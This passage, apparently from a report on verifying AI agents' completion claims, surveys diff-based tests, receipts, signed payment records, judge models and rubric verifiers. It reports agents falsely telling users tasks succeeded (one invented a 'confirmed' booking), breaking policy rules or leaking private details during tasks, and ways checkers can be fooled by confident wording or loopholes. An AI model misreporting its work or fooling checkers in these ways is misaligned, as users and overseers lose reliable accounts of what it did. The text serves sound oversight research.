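In AppWorld, older agents reported success in about three-quarters of the failed runs in which they set a status. AppWorld's developers wrote tests for each type of task. According to Chen and colleagues, these tests compare the databases before and after the run and check that the agent made all the expected changes and no unexpected ones. An agent can pass by reaching the same result in different ways.

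The "no unexpected changes" part is hard to get right. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks, introduced errors and ran the tests on the results. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. But in one task, where the agent had to ask colleagues for their share of a dinner bill, the tests passed a run that sent the last payment request twice. They matched each new request to the person who owed the money but didn't count the requests. Runs that repeated the last action passed in 39 of the 48 tasks. In 33 of those, Abrich's check found that the repeat made no extra change to the data, but in the other six it created a duplicate that the tests should have rejected. After Abrich added a rule about the number of new records, the tests rejected all six faulty runs and still passed the correct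 ones.

This doesn't show how often AppWorld's results are wrong, because Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests. Abrich also runs a company that makes software for checking automated actions. But agents do repeat requests. Of 249 AppWorld runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 issued the same request twice, and in six of those the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed AppWorld's tests, some because a test did count the requests. An agent that pays a deposit, gets no reply and tries again could pay twice, which is why the expectation for the dinner is *one* payment.

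Abrich found a different weakness in WorkArena, a test that uses business software in a web browser. WorkArena's check for unrequested changes to a form relied on a marker stored in the web page. Submitting the form loaded a new page, which usually erased the marker before the final check. All 36 runs that filled in an extra field passed when the check ran only after submission. A checker should therefore keep its "before" copy where the errand can't erase it.

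Pysklo and colleagues use a stricter rule. A run fails unless every change in the diff either matches an expectation or involves a field on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. This would catch a second payment or a deleted calendar entry without anyone having to anticipate it, but it can also fail a run over a harmless change to a field that nobody thought to list.

Microsoft released Fara-1.5, a family of small models that operate web browsers, in June 2026. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) built six simulated websites, including an email service and a calendar, and had a stronger model carry out tasks on them to produce training examples. When a task involves changing something, their system saves the website's database before and after the run and uses a program called sqldiff to list the differences row by row. A language model then judges whether these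 are the changes the task called for, "and nothing else".

Nobody has to write a separate test for each task, and the judge can recognise that a "last opened" time doesn't matter. But it can make mistakes that a fixed rule wouldn't, such as missing that 18 December is the wrong Friday. Awadallah and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts are more reliable than those of the model they use on live websites, where there is no database to compare. For a personal assistant, it would make sense to check the amount, date and recipients with fixed rules and leave only the unexplained changes to a model.

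### What a diff misses

Looking something up normally changes nothing in the user's accounts. If the agent reports that it searched the user's emails for guests' allergies, the diff is the same whether it read every email or none. For lookup tasks, Awadallah and colleagues compare the agent's answer with one they prepared in advance. On a real errand, the user doesn't have that answer, so somebody has to check the agent's record or repeat the search.

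An agent can also get the right result by doing something it wasn't allowed to do. If the user wanted to approve the deposit first and the agent paid £15 without asking, the bank statement will still look correct. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore also check the agent's record, for example to see whether it asked before paying. Fara-1.5's developers check for this separately and discard any run in which the agent took an irreversible step without the approval it needed.

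Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus measured how much a check of the outcome can miss. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and used GPT-5 to look for six kinds of violation in the records. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. The table shows the share of all runs that succeeded and the share that succeeded without a violation.

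| Model | Retail: success | Retail: success without a violation | Airline: success | Airline: success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

These runs ended in the right state, unlike those in which Advani counted false claims. Not all of them took a forbidden route, because the six kinds of violation include misstating the company's rules, inventing a price and not answering a question. Actions that broke a rule made up only 24–35% of the violations in the successful airline runs. Counting failed runs too, the judge found such actions in 9% of GPT-5's retail runs and 16% of its airline runs, compared with 50% and 64% for Mistral-Large-3.

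Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and agreed with about 94–95% of the flags. This supports the claim that the violations were real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, which might have biased the results in its favor. The models are now old enough that the exact rates probably don't apply to current assistants.

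An agent can make the correct change and still reveal private information. The joint test by the Singapore and Korea institutes scored correctness and data handling separately for three unnamed models. In Singapore's runs of its own six scenarios, one model completed 23 of 60 runs fully correctly, but only 10 of those were also fully safe. Another had 30 correct runs, of which 14 were safe. The third had 35, all of them safe, so the problem is avoidable.

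In one scenario, a customer asked about a late laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's details, which it wasn't allowed to give. Two of the models handled the order enquiry correctly in all ten of Singapore's runs, but never met all the safety criteria. A diff of the order database would not show that the agent disclosed the supplier's details, because it did so in conversation.

In another scenario, an agent had to email a meeting summary to people from two companies, and the notes mentioned that one company was considering suing the other. If the agent included that remark, any checker could find it in the sent-mail folder. But the email would still pass if the expectation covered only the recipients, date and action points. Baek and colleagues therefore wrote a separate criterion saying that emails to the outside company must not contain the remark.

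The dinner errand has the same weakness, because an invitation could meet every condition in the table and still tell Priya and Leo about Sam's recent diagnosis to explain the choice of restaurant. A user can't list every fact the agent should keep private, so a person or a model has to read the new messages as well as count them.

### Limits in a real home

The easiest accounts to read are often those the agent writes to. Many calendar and email services let a program read a user's data if the user agrees, often with read-only permission. Some banks do too. In Britain, for example, authorised apps can read a customer's transactions if the customer consents. Many small businesses offer no such access.

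A diff shows what changed in an account, but not whether what the agent wrote there is true. In one run of the Singapore–Korea test, an agent pressed the payment button on a flight-booking site and never saw a confirmation. It still added two flights to the calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. A calendar diff would have correctly listed two new entries, but since the agent had written both, they would not have shown that the flights were booked.

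Some accounts update late. A card payment may first appear as pending and take days to settle, and a phone that has been offline may show yesterday's calendar. If the bank shows no payment to Luca's a minute after the run, the checker should report that it can't tell yet and check again later. A second payment could also appear after a check that found only one, so even a successful result may need to be checked again the next day.

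Other people change the accounts as well. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own copy of the services, so every difference comes from the agent. In a home, a partner may move the dentist appointment or pay for groceries while the agent is working. Suppose that other people and automatic payments cause a change once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance of at least one such change during a run of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 15% for a 20-minute run and 95% for a six-hour run. A rule that fails a run for any unexplained change would fail most long errands because of changes the agent didn't make.

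Comparing the diff with the agent's record helps show who made a change. If the record contains no command that could have moved the dentist appointment, somebody else probably moved it, and the checker can ask the user instead of failing the run. This works only if the record is complete and the agent can't edit it. If the partner and the agent use the same login, the calendar's own history may not show which of them made the change.

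The snapshots also create a privacy risk. Copying a full mailbox and bank statement twice for every errand would give the checking program far more data than it needs to confirm one dinner. Baek and colleagues count retrieving more data than a task requires as a risk in itself for agents, and the same standard should apply to the checker. It could save only the identifiers of existing emails and open only the new ones. For the calendar, it could save a fingerprint of each entry, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. A change in the code would mean the entry had changed. The old entry can't be recovered from its fingerprint, however, so the checker could report that the dentist appointment had moved but not restore the old time.

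A checker usually can't read the restaurant's booking system, but the customer may be able to open a "my bookings" page, which the checker could save before and after the run. This page is usually the best record available, though it may not show changes staff made by hand. If the agent booked by phone, there may be no such page, and the user then has to rely on whatever the restaurant sends, such as a confirmation text or email, or ring the restaurant.

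## Using receipts and confirmations as evidence

A receipt is evidence from the other party that an action happened, such as a restaurant's confirmation email. It counts only to the extent that the other party really issued it and the checker got it without going through the agent.

A receipt is useful evidence only if the business issued it and the checker sees the original. A calendar entry that the agent marked "confirmed" can look like a receipt for a restaurant booking, but the restaurant didn't issue it. In other cases the receipt is real but the checker sees only the agent's version, which may report "request received" as "confirmed".

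Suppose the closing message about the dinner ends with "Confirmation number LC-4471". A language model can produce a plausible number as easily as a plausible sentence, so the number is only a claim until the checker enters it on the restaurant's website and finds the reservation. The lookup is worth doing even though most of the numbers that agents report are presumably real, because it takes seconds and an unchecked number doesn't establish that the table was booked.

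An email in the user's inbox may also fail the rule, because many mail systems let a program with full access add a message that nobody sent or delete a real one. If the restaurant cancels and the agent deletes the cancellation email, the original confirmation will still look valid. The user can guard against this by having the mail provider forward a copy of incoming mail to an account the agent can't access.

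### What each kind of receipt shows

| Receipt | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation page on screen | The website showed this page after the agent submitted the form | Whether staff still have to accept the booking |
| Confirmation email | The restaurant had recorded these details when it sent the email | Later changes and cancellations |
| Order number found on the merchant's site | The merchant's system holds this order now | Whether the merchant will honour it |
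| Accepted calendar invitation | The guest's account accepted this date and time | Whether there is a table |
| Acceptance by a guest's mail server | The server took the message | Whether the message reached the inbox, and whether the guest read it |
| Card authorisation | The card issuer approved the payment and set the money aside | Whether the restaurant will collect it |
| Card settlement | The restaurant collected the money | Which booking it was for |
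| Bank transfer sent | The money left the user's account | Whether it reached the right account |
| Refund promised | The company agreed to pay | Whether it has paid |
| Refund credited | The money is in the user's account | Whether it is the full amount |

A confirmation page meets the rule only if software outside the agent's control saved it. The agent's description of the page doesn't count.

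For email, acceptance, delivery and reading are separate events. A mail server that accepts a message can still put it in the spam folder or return it later. Read receipts don't help much, because guests can decline to send them. Some senders embed a tiny image to detect when somebody opens the message, but mail software may load the image without anyone reading the text. A reply from Sam saying "See you on the 11th" is better evidence than any of these, and it also confirms the date. The checker needs replies only if the agent claims that the guests know about dinner, not just that it emailed them.

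Card payments also happen in stages. When the card issuer authorises £15, it places a hold on the money, and the restaurant collects it later. If the restaurant never collects it, the hold eventually lapses. Some restaurants take card details only to charge people who don't turn up, and a hold for that purpose can look like a deposit in the banking app. A pending £15 charge therefore doesn't show that the agent paid the deposit. With a bank transfer, the user's statement shows the money leaving, but only the restaurant or its bank can confirm that it arrived.

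Refund confirmations are the easiest to read too much into, because the company's promise to pay is often a genuine, signed email. That email is good evidence of the promise, but only the user's bank account can show that the company paid.

### Testing a receipt

The restaurant's system records whatever the agent enters, so a genuine receipt can repeat the agent's mistake. In the run where the agent booked Luca's for Friday 18 December instead of Friday 11 December, suppose the restaurant has no "my bookings" page. Four minutes after the agent submits the form, an email arrives: "Your table for four is confirmed for Friday 18 December at 7 pm. Deposit received: £15." The checker compares the email with the errand.

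| Test | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's domain | It belongs to the booking service that Luca's website uses | Pass |
| Mail signature | It is valid for that domain | Pass |
| Name and party size | The user's name, four people | Pass |
| Amount | £15, which is under the limit and matches the bank entry | Pass |
| Time of the email | Four minutes after the agent's submission | Pass |
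| Date of the dinner | 18 December, but the user asked for 11 December | Fail |

A checker that added up the results would score this email five out of six and might accept it. Every test has to pass, because a receipt for the wrong night is proof that the errand went wrong, even if every other detail is correct.

The mail signature in the second row is usually DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's server uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the text and parts of the header. The domain's owner publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If the signature is valid, a server with the domain's secret key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since.

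DKIM doesn't show that the signing domain belongs to the restaurant. Anyone can register a domain with "lucas" in it and sign their mail correctly, so the checker should get the right domain from the restaurant's website or from earlier bookings. The signing domain can also differ from the one in the "From" line, so the checker needs to compare them. Mail providers often add a header line recording that the signature passed, but an agent that can insert messages could insert that line too. It is safer for the checker to run its own signature check, and to run it soon, because domain owners replace their keys. Some small restaurants send unsigned mail, so a missing signature makes a receipt weaker evidence but doesn't show that it is fake.

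A checker should also compare times, because an old confirmation can be mistaken for a new one. If the user took three friends to Luca's in November, the mailbox already contains a properly signed confirmation for four people, and a search for "Luca's confirmed" could easily find the wrong one. The checker should ignore anything older than the agent's submission, then look for later messages that change or cancel the booking.

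Many confirmations give only a weekday. If the email had read "Friday at 7 pm", the checker would have had to look for the date elsewhere, perhaps in an attached calendar file, or report that it couldn't tell.

A phone call to the restaurant, preferably to the number on its own website, can then settle the matter. It's better to ask "Which bookings do you have under this name?" than "Is our table confirmed for Friday at 7?", because the first question makes the person read out the date. Someone looking at the booking for 18 December could honestly answer yes to the second. The agent shouldn't make this call, because its report of the answer would be asserted evidence again.

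Extra receipts from the same booking system add little evidence. Suppose an agent enters the wrong date in 5% of its bookings. The confirmation page, the email and the text message will all show the wrong date in those bookings. If each were wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, all three would be wrong in only about one in 8,000 bookings.

### Signed payment records for agents

Companies are also developing receipts for purchases by agents. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for such purchases. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, it gave the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. A group in the alliance, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is now working on standards for purchases by agents.

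AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies several signed records. The user's permission is called a mandate.

| Record | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | The merchant offered this purchase on these terms |
| Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent within limits the user approved | The agent had permission to make this purchase |
| Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent within limits the user approved | The agent had permission to make this payment |
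| Checkout Receipt | The merchant | The merchant accepted or rejected the purchase |
| Payment Receipt | The merchant's payment processor | The payment succeeded or failed |

On the dinner errand, the user could approve a payment to Luca's of at most £20 and then go out. The user gives this approval on a screen that a language model doesn't control, such as one in a wallet app. When the agent finds a table, it signs mandates for that purchase, and the companies handling the payment check them against the user's limits. A £35 deposit would fail this check, so the problem would be caught before the payment rather than after it.

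However, these limits don't cover everything in the user's request. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on the merchant, the items, the amount and the date of payment, but not on the date of a reservation or the size of a party. The restaurant could give each table and time its own item number, or developers could define a new type of limit, which the protocol allows. Otherwise, the agent could book the wrong date, such as 18 December, and every signature would still be valid. The amount can also be misread. The documentation defines the maximum in the currency's smallest unit, so £20 is written as "2000", but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read 2000 as pounds would allow a payment a hundred times too large.

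A mandate proves permission, but that permission may come from the company behind the agent. In one version of the scheme, the user approves on the company's screen and the company then signs with its own key, so the merchant has to trust that the company asked the user.

The two receipts are better evidence of what happened because they come from the other side of the transaction. A successful Checkout Receipt contains an order number, and the Payment Receipt contains a payment number. Each also includes a fingerprint of the mandate it corresponds to, so a receipt for an earlier purchase won't match the current mandate. The Checkout Receipt is a partial exception to the rule about going through the agent. AP2 has the merchant return it to the agent, but a checker that verifies the signature would notice if the agent had altered it.

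The checker can't tell from a signature whether the agent has withheld a receipt, such as one reporting an error. AP2 treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker, and requires developers to protect these receipts from tampering by the shopping agent's model. The payment processor also sends its receipt to the company that supplied the card details, so the checker can look for it there.

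None of these records shows that the user got what they paid for. A successful Checkout Receipt means the merchant accepted the order, but a restaurant can accept a booking and still give the table away. In a dispute, the combined records can show what the user approved and what each company saw. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to handle disputes and how long companies must keep the records.

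The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which powered checkout inside ChatGPT, tracks an order after the purchase. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, once the user clicks "Buy" to complete the purchase, the merchant sends updates to a server that OpenAI runs. ACP's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* lists six states for an order: created, in manual review, confirmed, cancelled, shipped and fulfilled. An agent that reports "booked" when the state is still "created" may be claiming too much. Each update must contain the full order, so a checker that misses one can get the current order from the next.

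These updates list each refund's amount and type, which is either a reversal of the original payment or store credit. An agent that reads only the amount could report "you've got your £350 back" when the user has received store credit.

The merchant signs each update using HMAC, in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. OpenAI can tell that an update came from someone with the key. But OpenAI also has the key and could produce the same signature, so the update is weaker evidence for an outsider, such as a bank deciding a dispute. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which AP2 is designed to work with, avoids this problem. According to Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)*, merchants sign updates with a private key and list the matching public keys in a profile, so others can check the signature but can't forge it.

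A status of "fulfilled" shows only what the merchant has recorded, and a merchant can mark an order as fulfilled when the parcel has gone to the wrong house. An ACP order includes a link to a page showing its status, so the user can check the merchant's record without relying on the agent.

ACP's future looks uncertain. SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a software kit from August, supports the 17 April 2026 version and can send signed order updates. But Lumar's *ACP*, a web page last checked in November 2026, describes adoption as limited to early pilots and receding. The receipt for a dinner at a small restaurant will probably remain an ordinary email for some time.

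### Linking each claim to its evidence

A closing message with six claims may need evidence from four or five places, and a reviewer can easily accept one good receipt as proof of them all. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links each of an agent's conclusions to the evidence for it, so a reviewer can start from a claim and work backwards instead of reading the whole record.

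LEDGER runs beside the agent without relying on the agent to describe its own work. It first copies the session's record unchanged, and a conventional program sorts the copy into messages, commands, results and other entries. A language model then groups related entries into steps, and the steps into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds labelled links, showing for example that a command "produces" a file, a test "checks" a change, or a result "supports" a claim. The reviewer can follow these links from the final claim back to the original entries.

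Kim and colleagues tried this on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varied over the day. The links led from that finding to the tables and plot, then to the script that made them. The links also showed that the script had failed at first because an optional software package was missing, and that the agent had fixed and rerun it.

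In the other session, which is more relevant to completion claims, the agent added a route-finding function to a software library, and its first version passed the tests. It then looked at how similar functions handle missing locations, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. In its final message, it reported one passing run. LEDGER's links showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much of the claim the evidence supported. Similarly, the email from Luca's supports "a table for four" but not "on the Friday you asked for".

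These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often the links are right or whether reviewers catch more false claims with them. They acknowledge that the model's grouping and linking can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original entries visible. They also suggest building the links for one session several times to see whether the results agree.

For errands, the links would also need to record who issued the evidence and how the checker got it. LEDGER can link a claim to a file that the agent wrote, which makes sense when the file is the work the user asked for. On the dinner errand, however, it could link "your table is booked" to the agent's own calendar entry. The extra details would show the reviewer that the claim still had no receipt from the restaurant.

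## Checker models that read the agent's record

If the restaurant has sent no confirmation and the user can't look up the booking, the record of the run may be the only evidence left. Few users would want to read it, since an agent using a browser can produce dozens of screenshots on one errand. The simplest automatic check is to give the record to a second language model, called a checker model or judge, and ask whether the agent completed the errand. This check doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what each account should contain, but the verdict can be wrong if the record is incomplete or inaccurate, or if the model misreads it.

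### Asking a model for a verdict

Advani tried this check on 295 runs from tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service test. Roughly a third of the runs ended in false claims of completion, a third in real successes and a third in honest failures. Each judge labelled the task "completed" or "not completed" and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. Advani converted these answers into suspicion scores, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1, and "not completed" with confidence 0.9 stayed at 0.9.

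AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate false claims from real successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A judge below 0.5 tends to give the real success the higher score.

The table shows the AUROC of five judges under five prompts. In the last row, three of them also received the full task specification, including a list of the actions the agent should have taken.

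| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.488 | 0.530 |
| Record without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.534 |
| Whole record and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Record without any text by the agent | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.479 |
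| Whole record, to go through turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| Whole record and the task specification | 0.632 | – | – | 0.529 | 0.528 |

No combination scored above 0.65. Advani argues that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower with the specification than its best score without one. But that best score came from a different prompt. The prompts in the first and last rows differ only in the specification, and adding it raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632. That is still a poor result for a judge with a list of the correct actions.

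On AppWorld, which simulates personal apps, three judges saw only the sequence of commands, in some cases with the task. The best result was 0.537, and Sonnet scored as low as 0.274. These figures are harder to interpret because the agent failed in all 200 runs, falsely claiming success in half and admitting failure in the other half. The correct answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was therefore always no, and a judge that answered no with equal confidence every time would have scored 0.5. The test can't show whether judges can tell false claims from true ones, because it included no true claims of success.

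### Why the judges did badly

Advani's explanation is that judges reward signs of completion instead of checking whether the task was completed. On tau2-bench, the sign is confident closing language. When Advani compared only the failed runs, every judge under every prompt tended to rate runs where the agent admitted failure as more suspicious than runs where it falsely claimed success. This is partly reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but it means an agent can lower a judge's suspicion rating just by using confident language.

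Confident language was probably not the main problem. Deleting the closing message helped four of the five judges, but by at most 0.076, and deleting everything the agent had written left all five between 0.479 and 0.605. The judges apparently also struggled to tell from the commands and results whether the work was right. They may not have seen all of the evidence, because Advani cut each tool's reply to 300 characters when preparing records for a different detector, and the judges may have read the same shortened versions.

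Advani suggests that judges on AppWorld mistook long sequences of commands for finished work. That could explain the results on the hardest tasks, where agents that made false claims had used more commands than those that admitted failure. On the easiest tasks, the agents that made false claims had used fewer commands, so a judge that rewarded length should have favoured those that admitted failure.

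The judges were also fairly old, dating from 2024 and 2025, and several of the agents they judged were newer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest judge, scored highest under every prompt, so current models may well do better. The sample was also small, with about 95 false claims and 105 successes, so the best score of 0.640 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08.

Judge models of a similar age did better in experiments by Xu and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.72–0.84. Most of the failures involved a broken tool, a missing file or a file without the answer, which left traces in the record. The judges did about as well with the last 30% of the record as with all of it. A judge may therefore be much better at detecting that a card was rejected than that a reservation was made for the wrong Friday.

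### Counting words and commands

Advani also tried a much faster check, a small statistical program that counts words and pairs of words. It learns from labelled runs which words and pairs tend to accompany false claims, then scores each new run. Scoring takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge. On tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83. On AppWorld, a version that counted commands reached 0.95, but it only had to separate false claims from admitted failures, so that figure doesn't show how well it would recognise a true claim.

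Such a program learns which kinds of run tend to go wrong, but it cannot determine whether a reservation exists. In AppWorld, for example, an agent that repeatedly read the payment history and then stopped was likely to have made a false claim, whereas one that repeatedly tried to place an order was more likely to report that it had failed.

The program is mainly useful for choosing which runs to examine more carefully. The table shows its results on tau2-bench when it flagged the most suspicious runs.

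| Runs flagged | False claims found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best judge found only 13% of false claims when it flagged 10% of runs, but the tests of the judge and the program used different mixes of runs. The published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's runs contained false claims, compared with 7% of the program's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false claims by flagging 10% of its runs. Adjusting for the mix raises the judge's figure to roughly 16%, still far below the program's 72%.

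The program does much worse on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70, depending on the version. Adding 50–100 labelled examples of each class from the new area raised the simplest version's AUROC to 0.79–0.83. A company with thousands of restaurant bookings could collect that many examples, but an assistant also handles rare errands for which nobody has labelled any.

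Rewording an agent's closing message can also change the program's verdict. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, and the program then classified 10 of the 50 as false claims. Advani treats these changed verdicts as a weakness, but the rewritten messages were false, so the 40 that the program apparently didn't flag seem more worrying.

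### A checker with a written rubric

Microsoft researchers had much better results with a more elaborate checker. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, published in April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, which checks agents that operate websites. It makes many narrow judgements before it gives a verdict. On the dinner errand, it would work like this:

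1. A model reads the request, but not the record, and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. The criteria might be the right table, a deposit of at most £20, and an email to each guest.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. The verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and extracts the evidence from them.
4. It scores the rubric from the agent's actions alone, then again with the screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
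5. It looks for things nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the basket.
6. It decides separately whether the user got what they wanted.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

The process score is the points the agent earned on the rubric divided by the points available. Suppose the table is worth 4 points, the deposit 3 and the emails 3. An agent that forgets Sam might earn 2 of the 3 email points and score 0.9. The outcome is still a failure, because the user asked for three emails. Some criteria are conditional, such as "if there is no table at 7 pm, ask before booking another time". If the condition doesn't arise, the verifier leaves that criterion out of both totals.

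| What happened | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant was full, and the agent reported this | Full | Failure |
| The agent booked the wrong Friday | Reduced | Failure |
| The agent booked the right table but added a paid extra | Partly reduced | Failure |
| The agent stopped before paying, although it had permission | Reduced | Failure |

Only the outcome matters for judging whether "All done" is true. The process score helps a developer see whether the agent or the restaurant caused a failure.

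### How often the verifier is wrong

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older checkers. WebVoyager's checker gives a model the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge gives it selected screenshots and the list of actions. All three judged runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Microsoft staff labelled 140 runs, and people working for the browser company Browserbase labelled another 106. The false-accept rate is the share of failed runs that a checker passes as successful.

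| Checker and model | False accepts, Microsoft | Successes rejected, Microsoft | False accepts, Browserbase | Successes rejected, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

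Giving the older checkers a better model made them stricter, so they passed fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier had the lowest false-accept rate on both sets, and it didn't reject many more successes than the other checkers did when they used the same model. Its design, as well as GPT-5.2, therefore contributes to its low rate. It still rejected almost a third of the successful runs, so a user who phoned the restaurant after every rejection would make many unnecessary calls.

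The 8% is probably a better guide than the 1%, because the researchers refined the verifier using the 140 Microsoft runs. Even at 8%, many of the verifier's passes can be wrong when failures are common. The published rates imply that only about one in six of the Browserbase runs succeeded and that roughly a third of the runs the verifier passed were failures. If the agent had succeeded in 70% of runs, about 5% of the passes would have been wrong.

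The Browserbase labels also need some caution. People first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasons and could change their minds. The table uses the later labels. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the researchers' comparison of the two stages, the verifier's kappa was 0.39 with the first labels and 0.63 with the later ones. Before seeing any verdicts, the people had a kappa of 0.57 with each other. The researchers' claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the later labels.

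People changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. The verifier's output may have wrongly persuaded some of them, but one person's comments suggest that it often identified real mistakes. In one run, the agent had to find a weekly house cleaner. It selected "weekly" as a filter on one website, then recommended a cleaner from a different source without confirming that the cleaner was available weekly. The person had at first given the agent credit for selecting the filter.

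Another way to test a checker is to plant faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) audits judges on multi-step tool runs this way. Its labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run can be counted as a false alarm without later review.

The results are weaker evidence about completed bookings than they seem. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes training the agent to stop before steps such as reserving a table or paying, unless it has permission. The verifier counts stopping there as a success if the user hasn't given permission. Many of the "successful" bookings in these tests may therefore have ended on the last page before the booking. Those runs don't show how well the verifier distinguishes "request received" from "confirmed".

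### Which design changes helped

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement to better rubrics. Earlier rubrics included requirements that nobody had stated. For a task to find an event and songs by its performers, the old rubric also had criteria for ticket information and web links, and a run that should have passed scored 5 out of 9. Without the invented criteria, it scored 5 out of 6.

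Writing the rubric separately from scoring also helped. When one model did both in a single call, it tended to write lenient criteria that matched what the agent had done. The verifier also stopped penalising the same mistake twice. If an agent picks the wrong neighbourhood but then searches it properly for hotels, it now loses points only for the neighbourhood.

The researchers emphasise that the gains came from these changes together, and they don't fully test each one alone. Small differences are hard to measure anyway. In a later experiment, the verifier's kappa on outcomes ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, because the models wrote different rubrics each time.

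### A limit on false alarms

A developer has to decide how suspicious a run must look before the assistant bothers its user. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold for any checker that gives scores. It guarantees a limit on false alarms, meaning successful runs that the checker flags.

Suppose a developer has 22 restaurant bookings that people have confirmed were successful. A checker gives each run a suspicion score after every step, and the highest score across all 22 runs is 0.8. The developer then decides to flag any run whose score ever goes above 0.8. If this rule flagged more than 10% of successful bookings in general, the chance that all 22 would stay at or below 0.8 would be less than 0.9²², or about 9.8%. The developer can therefore be about 90% confident that the rule flags at most 10% of successful bookings.

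With 21 bookings the chance would be 10.9%, which is slightly too high for 90% confidence. In general, for a false-alarm limit α and a permitted chance δ that the limit fails, the number of known successes n must satisfy:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Limiting false alarms to 5% with 90% confidence requires 45 successes, and limiting them to 1% requires 230. With fewer, the method stays within the limit only by flagging nothing, which makes the checker useless.

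This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the checker misses. To find more of them, *E-valuator* replaces the raw scores with a ratio that it learns from a separate set of labelled runs. If a pattern of scores is three times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, the ratio is 3. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the method found 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes. A simple cut-off on the checker's raw scores found 84% of failures but flagged 60% of successes.

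For completion claims, a guaranteed limit on false *accepts* would be more useful. Sadhuka and colleagues mention that their method can also provide one. To ensure, again with 90% confidence, that the checker passes at most 10% of failed runs, the developer would need at least 22 runs known to have failed. The checker would then withhold approval from more of the successful runs.

Both guarantees depend on new runs resembling the labelled ones. A new version of the agent or a redesigned booking site could make new runs differ without any visible sign. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and question answering, so its performance on errands is unknown.

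### Reading the agent's internal activity

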